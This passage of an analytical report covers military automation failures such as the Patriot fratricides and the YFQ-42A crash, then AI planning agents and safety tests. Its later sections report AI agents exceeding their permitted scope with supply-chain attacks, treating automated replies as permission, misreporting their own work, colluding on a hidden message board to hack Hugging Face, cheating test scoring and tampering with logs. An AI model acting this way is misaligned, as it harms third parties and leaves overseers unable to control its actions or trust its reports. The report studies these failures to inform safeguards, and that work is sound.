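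All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but the battery had not loaded them. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The British board thought this might explain the missing codes. Without the equipment, the crew also could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

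The board also concluded that, had the crew waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time available for the decision at less than ten seconds rather than a minute, perhaps because he counted from a later point in the engagement. In a minute, the crew might have been able to question a neighbouring unit, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject what was on the screen.

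The American account put more emphasis on the aircraft than the British one did. US Central Command, which ran the war, said the failed transponder led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and its investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the battery's software, rules, training, isolation or IFF procedures. Both accounts could be right, since a working transponder would have prevented the shot, and narrower criteria or a short delay might have prevented it too.

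Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile and destroyed the Patriot equipment without hurting anyone, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. In a mixed force, a machine's mistake can also lead a person to attack his own side.

#### An order to get ready

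After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each shot. According to Hawley, batteries left the software in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier when a battery near Karbala mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile. A second battery made the same mistake seconds later. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that the two batteries and their command centre grew more confident because their reports seemed to confirm one another.

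Hawley writes that the officer in charge at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant the batteries to prepare, but because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the computer was following a false track caused by radar interference. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker, there was no ballistic missile at the position the computer had tracked, but the seeker found the F/A-18 and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

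According to Central Command's summary, as the Post reported it, the command centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, the person whose order caused the shot had not decided to shoot. The safeguard had made the system harder to understand, because "ready" now meant "fire" whenever the computer was tracking a supposed missile. A pilot who changes a CCA's permissions in flight could make a similar mistake if the effect of a command depends on a mode someone else set earlier.

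The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each mistook an aircraft for a missile once in 1,000 observations. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same aircraft once in a million. But if shared software led the second to repeat the first one's mistake one time in ten, both would be wrong once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they were close together and following the same aircraft. The second battery may therefore have helped create the error it seemed to confirm. Four CCAs running identical software could likewise agree that an aircraft is hostile and all be wrong for the same reason.

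#### Many friendly aircraft and few missiles

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that the coalition flew 41,000 sorties during the war, while Patriot faced only nine enemy missiles. Patriot engaged all nine and also shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements (18%) were fratricides. Yet it shot down only one aircraft for every 20,500 friendly sorties. With so few enemy missiles, keeping fratricides below 1% of engagements would have required shooting down fewer than about one aircraft for every 450,000 friendly sorties.

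In a larger missile war, with 900 Iraqi missiles fired at defended areas and Patriot engaging them all, two fratricides would have made up only about 0.2% of engagements. The board said that a largely automatic system with operators who trusted it suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. Trust in a targeting system should therefore depend on how many friendly aircraft are nearby as well as on how often the software is right. A CCA that performs well against a large enemy air force could be much more dangerous to its own side on a patrol where almost everything it detects is friendly.

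#### Trained to trust the system

Patriot crews had become less able to notice when the computer was wrong. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army cut training and used less experienced crews after 1991, when it thought automation had proved itself. He calls the result automation bias. In his view, an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

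Many of the problems were known before the war. *Machine Failing* reports that operational tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. The Defense Science Board said that the IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises and that the board was "puzzled" by the lack of a robust fix. Hawley had warned about automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recalls that a senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account, but the test results support his view that the Army had been warned.

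People who studied the accidents agree on most of the facts but disagree about the best remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over each engagement, but *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had very little time or information for overruling the computer. It argues that the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, should have involved operators early, while the design was still easy to change. The Tornado case favours doing both. The battery's crew decided to fire, but the icon and the unanswered IFF signal pointed to the same wrong conclusion. A person's approval adds little protection if everything that person knows about the target comes from the system they are supposed to check.

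#### Changes after the accidents

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, reacted to the second shootdown by forbidding batteries to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This stopped the fratricides, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for crews to request permission. Hawley writes that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, and that luckily there were no more missiles to shoot. The rule could have done serious harm, because the Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine missile interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable one. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

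Slower changes followed. The Army added satellite radio links between Patriot battalions and higher headquarters, and software to identify and classify aircraft better, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. Trainers introduced situations like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of every kind of IFF failure.

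The results were mixed. In a test of upgraded Patriot software around 2006, Hawley saw "all-too-frequent" fratricides and conditions that lead to them, often with the same human errors as in Iraq. He wrote in 2017 that fratricides still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that the Army had not substantially lengthened training. He gives no rates, so we can't tell how much safer Patriot became.

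The problem extends beyond Patriot. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another aircraft. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that this happened a week after the ship's group entered the area and hours after the group first attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The crew said Houthi drones and missiles had arrived sooner than expected. As in 2003, people were defending themselves against missiles while their own aircraft flew nearby.

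### A fighter destroys its own side's drone

On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik drone over the town of Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. The S-70 is jet-powered and about the size of a fighter, and Russia has been developing it to fly with the crewed Su-57. Video from the ground showed two aircraft close together before a missile hit one of them. The wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory, where Ukrainian specialists examined it.

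The usual explanation is that the drone's operators lost control and the fighter pilot destroyed it to keep it from landing largely intact in Ukrainian territory. This fits the video and the location, but Russia has published no investigation. Outsiders don't know how much of the flight the software was controlling, whether jamming or a fault broke the link, or what the drone should have done after losing it. Any changes Russia made are also secret.

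If the usual explanation is right, the pilot made a sound decision and this was not a fratricide in the same sense as the Patriot cases. The incident shows that a crewed aircraft can act as the last safeguard for an uncrewed one. The pilot had a missile and could see that the drone was flying the wrong way. A pilot who was out of missiles, busy with an enemy or leading several drones at once couldn't provide that safeguard. A built-in command to turn back or crash in a safe area would be cheaper, but it would need to work even when the rest of the software, or the link, had failed.

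### Drone boats and a destroyer's touch screen

In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters obtained video of the collision and reported it that August. The boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea. In an earlier accident, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but he was rescued.

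People nearby could see both boats moving but lacked the time or means to stop them. A source told Reuters that software failures and human error caused the accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Pentagon then suspended a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the autonomy suppliers. Neither the Navy nor the boat makers explained the causes publicly, so it's unclear which company's software failed and what the human errors were.

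The most useful detail for CCAs is the reported breakdown between systems from different companies. The common standard for CCA software may help one company's software exchange data with another's aircraft, but testers also have to find out what happens when one stops responding. For example, if the autonomy software loses contact with the engine controls, the vehicle might stop, carry on at its last speed or wait for an operator. A towed boat that accelerates or a patrolling jet that keeps flying straight could be following its instructions rather than malfunctioning.

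Crewed ships can also collide because of badly designed automation. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The ship's navigation system was in a backup mode, which let crew at different stations take over steering and left them unsure who controlled which propeller. *Machine Failing* notes that the system had replaced mechanical throttles with a touch screen, and that crews regularly disabled the screen to avoid accidental rudder changes. Safety investigators concluded that the design made the operators' errors more likely, though they also found that the crew on watch were acutely tired.

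The Navy dismissed the McCain's senior officers and planned to bring back physical throttles. The crew could see the tanker and feel the ship turn, but someone supervising a drone boat from another ship would have to notice the same confusion on a screen.

### The loss of a YFQ-42A

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026 at General Atomics' airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, engineers changed the software, and flights resumed on 20 May.

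The centre of gravity is the point where the aircraft's weight balances. If it is further back than the autopilot is set for, the nose responds more sharply when the control surfaces move. If the aircraft is heavier than the autopilot is set for, it needs more speed or a higher angle to stay in the air. An autopilot with the wrong figures may therefore give commands that don't suit the aircraft's actual weight and balance. Shortly after take-off, the aircraft has little height in which to recover, and a CCA has no pilot aboard to feel that it is handling wrongly.

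According to the published account, a flight-control failure unrelated to mission autonomy caused the crash. The crash is therefore weak evidence for or against letting the mission software make more decisions. But anyone flying beside the jet needs both the mission software and the autopilot to work, and a good record for the mission software is little evidence that the autopilot is reliable.

Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) reports that the fault was in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot built for the CCA prototype. "Miscalculation" could mean that the software received the wrong weight, estimated it badly or used a wrong formula, and each would need different tests. Fuel use and missile launches also change an aircraft's weight and balance during flight, so a fix that works on take-off should be tested with different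 loads. According to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, the company's president said it was applying the lessons to its growing fleet.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force told Breaking Defense that the response "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". Losing an aircraft in a desert test is better than finding the same fault in a war, but the Air Force could say this about almost any test accident whose cause it fixed. The evidence for the approach would be stronger if engineers showed that ground tests or simulations could not have found the error first. The prompt correction does compare well with the handling of Patriot, whose classification faults appeared in tests and were still there when the war began.

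### Ground robots and drones in Ukraine

Accident investigations cover single failures, whereas soldiers in Ukraine use uncrewed systems beside infantry every day. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. Most of these machines carry supplies, lay mines or bring back the wounded, and a few have guns. Nearly all are remotely piloted. An operator in a shelter steers the robot through its camera, often with help from a drone overhead. In small attack drones, the most common form of autonomy is software that controls only the final part of the flight, guiding the drone into a target the operator has picked on the screen.

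This limited autonomy mainly helps when a drone loses its radio link, which usually happens close to the target because of jamming or because the drone drops behind a building or hill. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If so, a unit would need one or two drones per hit instead of roughly seven. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and results vary with the target and the amount of jamming. It also covers only hits on targets the operator chose, so it doesn't show whether the software could choose targets well.

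Another solution is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. Jamming can't affect the cable, but a tree or shell splinter can break it. Ground robots have more trouble staying connected because they travel through mud, ruins and trenches that block radio signals. A robot that loses its link often stops where it is. The operator may regain control through a satellite terminal or a relay drone, but otherwise someone has to send another robot, go out to fetch it or abandon it. Stopping is safer for nearby infantry than driving on without control and with a loaded gun, but it can leave a wounded passenger in the open.

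Ukrainian units have publicized some striking successes with robots. The 3rd Assault Brigade said in July 2025 that flying drones and explosive-carrying ground robots had forced Russian soldiers to surrender without any Ukrainian infantry in the attack, and that drones had then guided the prisoners to Ukrainian lines. That November, a medical battalion said a robot had rescued a soldier trapped for 33 days with a leg wound, after several earlier attempts had failed. Another unit reported that a robot armed with a machine gun had held a position for about six weeks.

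People were still close to each of these operations. Soldiers had to take charge of the prisoners and occupy the captured ground. The machine-gun robot reportedly went back for ammunition and maintenance about every two days, and remote operators chose its targets. Infantry remain better than robots at searching buildings, dealing with civilians, clearing a jammed gun and deciding whether a man with his hands up is surrendering. Robots have moved many people a few kilometres back from the most dangerous places, which saves lives, but usually someone still has to control the machine from further away.

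The war in Ukraine is strong evidence that soldiers will depend on uncrewed machines for specific tasks when the alternative is very dangerous. It is weaker evidence that they trust AI agents to act on their own, because a soldier who sends ammunition on a remotely piloted robot is mainly trusting the vehicle, its radio and the soldier controlling it.

### Where the failures came from

| Case | Machine | Interface or training | Coordination |
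|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Missile criteria were too broad; the aircraft's IFF failed without warning | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Missing IFF codes, a weak link to headquarters and a route that ignored the Patriot batteries |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The computer followed a false missile track | On Hawley's account, an order to get ready caused an automatic shot | Two batteries and a command centre reinforced the same mistake |
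| S-70, 2024 | Operators probably lost control; cause not public | Not known | The fighter appears to have destroyed the drone on purpose |
| Drone boats, 2025 | Software failed, according to Reuters' source | Human error, with few details | Systems from different suppliers failed to communicate |
| YFQ-42A, 2026 | The autopilot miscalculated weight and balance | None reported | None reported |

Only the YFQ-42A crash fits in a single column, and its explanation is also one of the shortest. The Patriot cases spread across all three, perhaps because several of the investigations lasted more than a year. A longer inquiry into the YFQ-42A crash might have covered why the company's reviews missed the error, or what the people monitoring the take-off could see and do. An empty cell in the table may mean either that nothing went wrong in that area or that investigators did not examine it.

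The columns also affect one another. Patriot's broad criteria became deadly because crews trusted them and had no second source of information, as their communications equipment hadn't arrived. Better software, better training or a working link might each have saved the Tornado. This is an argument for keeping several safeguards on CCAs that fail for different reasons. A pilot's approval, an IFF reply and a safe return route give less protection if all three depend on the same radio.

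How quickly developers can correct a fault also matters. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the Air Force's planning software had trouble loading as the number of flights grew. Its developers made several fixes within 12 hours of hearing from users. *Machine Failing* cites this as evidence for frequent updates. The case supports keeping developers in close contact with operators, but a fix to a CCA's targeting software would need much more testing than a fix to planning software, which does not fire missiles.

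### Gaps in the record

The most detailed evidence is secret. The Defense Science Board's full Patriot report is classified, and the public summary has about three pages on what happened and what to do about it. The Post reported that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. A spokeswoman then said no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command centre. Both may be true, but outsiders can't tell why the recommendation was not followed.

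Sources differ on Patriot's share of friendly-fire incidents. *Machine Failing* puts it at 25% of 12 engagements, apparently because it includes the F-16's attack on a battery. Hawley's figure of 18%, or two of 11, excludes that attack because Patriot didn't fire. This difference is much smaller than the statistical uncertainty, since two fratricides in 11 engagements are compatible with a long-run share anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

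Most of the newer cases lack a figure for how often the systems worked. One YFQ-42A crashed, but calculating a loss rate requires the fleet's flight hours, which the 3/n calculation can't supply. The same is true of the drone boats and the S-70. Zelensky's figure of 22,000 missions is closer to what's needed, but it doesn't include how many robots arrived, lost their link or endangered soldiers. Units also have good reasons to publicize rescues but not failures, such as a robot stopping in a minefield.

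Companies have similar incentives. General Atomics explained its own accident while competing for further CCA work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the Air Force took part in the review. That makes the company's explanation more credible, but the Air Force also wants the programme to succeed. An independent board with access to the flight data, like the British inquiry, would be more credible.

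Official inquiries can also have blind spots, because investigators who look mainly at the crew will tend to find crew errors. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Pentagon produced a 153-page report. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references in it to the ship's captain and none to RCA, the company that developed the combat system.

Near misses could fill part of the gap because they are more common than accidents. Pilots in 2003 were afraid to fly near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often, according to *Machine Failing*. If the Army had counted those locks each month, it might have noticed the problem before anyone died. CCA squadrons could keep a similar count of wrong classifications, lost links and unexpected manoeuvres, as long as crews weren't penalised for reporting them.

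## Tests of AI agents that plan and advise

Near misses are easiest to count when a machine can go wrong in only a few known ways, such as Patriot classifying aircraft as missiles. An agent built on a large language model can go wrong in many more ways, because people can give it almost any task they can put into words. The model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. To make it an agent, engineers add a program that supplies a goal, instructions and tools, such as a database search or a route calculator. The model writes a step, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

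The software that flies the X-62A and the CCAs has a much narrower job than a planning agent. It turns measurements into manoeuvres, so engineers can write many of its limits as numbers, such as a minimum altitude. A planning agent's limits are usually in words, which can be ambiguous. For example, "Use only the aircraft assigned to this mission" doesn't make clear whether a plan can include a tanker that serves several missions. The risk also depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only draft a plan for an officer has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can also send orders.

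Companies also replace the underlying model often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned a successor for October. It cancelled that release, but a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available about two weeks before British testers published results on it, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A staff officer could therefore use the same planning screen all year with two or three models behind it.

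### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tested planning software in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants were mainly battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control centre. In each experiment, company and Air Force programmers worked beside them in Las Vegas for about two weeks, building prototypes for one staff task. The Air Force doesn't say in its accounts which prototypes used language models, so the results apply to AI planning tools in general.

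| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out which actions are possible, allowed and desirable, from attack to rescue | Choose the best available weapon system for a target | Write whole courses of action, such as an airstrike or a move from a damaged base |
| Participants | US and Canadian battle managers; five software teams | US Air Force battle managers; seven software teams | US, Canadian and British operators; seven software teams |
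| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Number of options | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many as people working alone | No total published |
| Share judged workable | Error rate on a par with people's | Accuracy on a par with people's; 70% valid in one case | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
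| Who judged | An unnamed assessment team | Judges not named; an Air Force laboratory unit collected data on the operators | The Air Force, which did not name the judges |

In DASH 1, the battle managers worked through a combat scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them, as Henley (2025) explained in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Some of the gain may therefore have come from practice. The assessors could have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools by giving half the crews the tools first. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it could easily explain part of the improvement in quality.

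In the DASH 2 experiment, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. A battle manager who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need more than 50 hours to read one company's output, so in practice software would have to choose which ones a commander saw.

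Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave a more cautious account than the official release. He said that people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes while the software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. To catch such a mistake, someone has to know the sensor and check the forecast, which takes up some of the time the software saved.

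According to the official release, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90% in one case. Programmers can often find such a correction once they have seen the answers. The evidence would be stronger if the corrected tool had then scored 90% on new problems.

The most striking result came from DASH 3, where 97% of the best tool's plans were judged workable, against 48% of the human ones. But the people worked under harder conditions than usual. They had an hour to solve problems involving several military services, and most had trained mainly for air operations. One relatively junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. Classification rules also kept the real networks and data out of the experiment, so participants used unfamiliar substitutes.

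Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave these caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but only the people forgot parts of it under pressure. However, the company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworded the guidance so its software could process them. In a real headquarters, where reports arrive late and contradict each other, someone would have to keep doing that work.

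The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people's overall results. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans, and each plan had an 80% chance of being workable, the luckiest tool would score about 89% on average. Such luck could make the best tool look better than it is, though it can't explain a gap between 48% and 97%. The Air Force has not published the number of plans, so outsiders can't work out the margin of error.

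Weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH 2, played only a small part in DASH 3. Henley (2026) explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include it, so staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no "hallucinations", meaning false or irrelevant output from the AI. This is encouraging, but a plan with no false statements can still omit relevant weather, such as a cloud layer.

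Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that forces can carry out. If software did all 13 steps and got each one right 97% of the time, and nobody caught its mistakes, only about 67% of plans would be free of error (0.97 to the power of 13). People would check the work between steps, but the published DASH 3 figures compare software with people and don't show how many of the software's mistakes a person would catch. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and said this increased her trust, which is calibrated if she finds the missing 20% each time.

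The published results also combine different kinds of failure. A plan may be unworkable because the aircraft would run out of fuel, or unacceptable because it uses a weapon the commander has forbidden. The DASH 1 tools were supposed to respect rules of engagement, but the Air Force did not report separately how often the tools broke those rules. The best evidence on whether agents respect such limits comes from civilian tests in 2026.

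### Agents that exceeded their authorized scope

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release by giving it a security task in a simulated network. In 29.2% of runs, the agent completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the permitted scope. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The rate was 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity.

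AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets outside that scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval and went ahead, even when its written reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

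A less capable model can also complete few attacks because its attempts fail. This might explain part of the difference between Astra and Sol, but probably not all of it, because AISI found that Astra carried out several kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra was less likely to take unauthorized or destructive actions in simulated office work.

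Both sets of results can be right, because most coding tasks give an agent little reason to leave its permitted area, whereas AISI built its test around situations like those in which earlier agents had done so. An agent might therefore behave well for months and then exceed its limits when it cannot complete a task by permitted means. Socket cautions that OpenAI's findings do not show that Astra will reliably stay within scope in every environment.

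In one of those earlier incidents, during AISI's own cyber tests in July 2026, an agent on the live internet tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The volunteer who maintained the project refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a closed environment. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but didn't state how they could use the internet. OpenAI reports that this omission may have contributed to the incident.

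In the largest incident, hundreds of agents taking a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set in July worked together to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board, although each ran in a separate closed environment. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, and some tried to tamper with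 the logs.

The logs would worry a military staff most, because it would rely on them to reconstruct how a bad order came about. A force can reduce the risk of tampering by storing logs where the agent has no permission to write. Cheating is harder to rule out. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A planning agent that can query the simulator used to score its plans might settle on one that exploits a programming error, such as an aircraft that uses no fuel in a turn. That plan would score well but leave a real aircraft without enough fuel.

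In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks without help. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Commanders face a similar trade-off with staff officers, whom they want to keep looking for a tanker after the first request fails without taking another unit's tanker unasked.

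### From cyber tests to a military staff

These figures don't measure how often a military planning aid would fail. The tests gave cyber tasks to general-purpose models, some with safeguards off, and in AISI's tests the task was itself an attack. A planning aid that can only read a few databases and write a draft could not carry out most of the actions AISI counted. A military supplier might also train its model differently or give it stricter instructions.

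The results show that an agent's competence at a task doesn't establish that it will obey the task's limits. Astra later completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack in all 11 runs that were not cut short, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12, whereas Sol never succeeded. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave both Astra models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even without that error, a perfect score would show only that a model can do the work. An air force that chose its planning agent by DASH-style scores could get the most capable one without learning whether it stays within its orders.

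A drafting tool can also exceed its scope in the plans it writes. It might assign aircraft that belong to another command, route a drone through closed airspace, or say it has checked fuel figures when it hasn't. Such a false claim resembles the inaccurate reporting in GPT-6.1 Astra, and a reviewer who believes it will skip the check. Staffs also have reasons to give agents more tools, which makes the civilian results more relevant with each addition. For example, an agent that can task a drone to look at a bridge saves an officer a phone call.

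Testers could measure obedience by setting problems in which the best plan requires something forbidden. If an agent stayed within its limits in 300 such problems, the 3/n rule would put its rate of violations below 1%. A staff that gave the agent 100 such problems a day could still see up to one violation a day on average. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 problems, which computers can run far faster than an air force can log flight hours. But the problems would have to be realistic enough that the agent did not change its behavior because it was being tested, and testers would have to run them again with each new model. The problems could also become outdated quickly. AISI had expected its hardest network test to remain useful for months, but models passed it on their first attempt.

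Restrictions enforced outside the model are more dependable than instructions given to it. If the agent's account can't send orders, a badly worded instruction won't change that, and ordinary software can reject any plan that uses an aircraft missing from an approved list. The permission requests in AISI's test also suggest that an approval should come from an identified person and specify the action it allows. Otherwise, staff in a busy headquarters could respond to a request with something as vague as "use your best judgement". Such checks are much less useful when each step is allowed but the combined result is not, for example when several permitted drone flights together reveal where a crewed attack will come from.

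### One mistake in many orders

A planning agent in a mixed force can spread an error further than a pilot or a single CCA can. For example, an agent using an outdated altitude table might assign returning crewed fighters to the same altitude block as a CCA patrol. Its orders would all agree with each other, so neither the pilots nor the CCA supervisors would see a contradiction. If two human staffs had planned the flights separately, their orders would probably have conflicted, and someone would have checked why.

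The average number of errors can hide this danger. If 50 crews each independently plan one flight a day, with a 1% chance of a serious mistake, there will be an average of 0.5 bad plans a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in ten billion. If one agent plans all 50 flights, with a 1% chance each day of a mistake that affects every plan, the average is the same, but all 50 plans will be wrong together about once every 100 days. A force can usually absorb the loss of one aircraft, but 50 bad plans on the same day could lose a battle.

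Running several copies of the model and taking a majority vote helps less than it seems, because the copies can share an error, as the two Patriot batteries did. If each of three copies is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. If half of each copy's errors come from a shared cause, such as a gap in their training, the majority is wrong about 2.7% of the time. Adding more copies can't bring that below 2.5%, because all the copies give the same wrong answer 2.5% of the time.

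The Hugging Face incident adds a second way for agents to fail together. The agents shared methods on the message board, so a technique one agent found could spread to hundreds. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that several models were involved, which suggests that using different models is not enough to prevent such failures if the agents can communicate. It is unclear how many of the agents would have behaved the same way alone. A staff that uses one agent to check another would need to prevent them from communicating, which OpenAI's separate environments did not do.

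A better check uses different information and a different method. A conventional program can calculate fuel and distances, while an officer who has not seen the agent's plan works out one part of the problem. The officer will be slower, so a staff might reserve the officer's check for orders that put crewed and uncrewed aircraft close together. The staff could also send a new plan to a few units first, though there may be no time to wait during a missile attack.

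When a supplier replaces the model, every headquarters that uses it may get the same new fault on the same day. A force could keep using the old version until it has run regression tests on the new one and had people examine the plans that differ between the two. This would still miss mistakes that both versions make.

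## Rules and doctrine on who commands an uncrewed system

The best-known American policy on military autonomy probably doesn't apply to an AI agent that only writes plans. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers weapon systems and excludes cyber tools and unarmed platforms. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) that carries only sensors may also fall outside the directive, even if a pilot fires a missile based on its reports.

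### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central rule, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately flexible, so much depends on the more specific requirements around it. Tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't finish within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. A weapon that has lost its link can't get that input, so it must break off.

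The directive also requires controls that make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. The Patriot batteries of April 2003 would not have met this requirement if Hawley is right that an order to ready the launchers caused one to fire.

Autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input, need senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. Before it enters service, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research.

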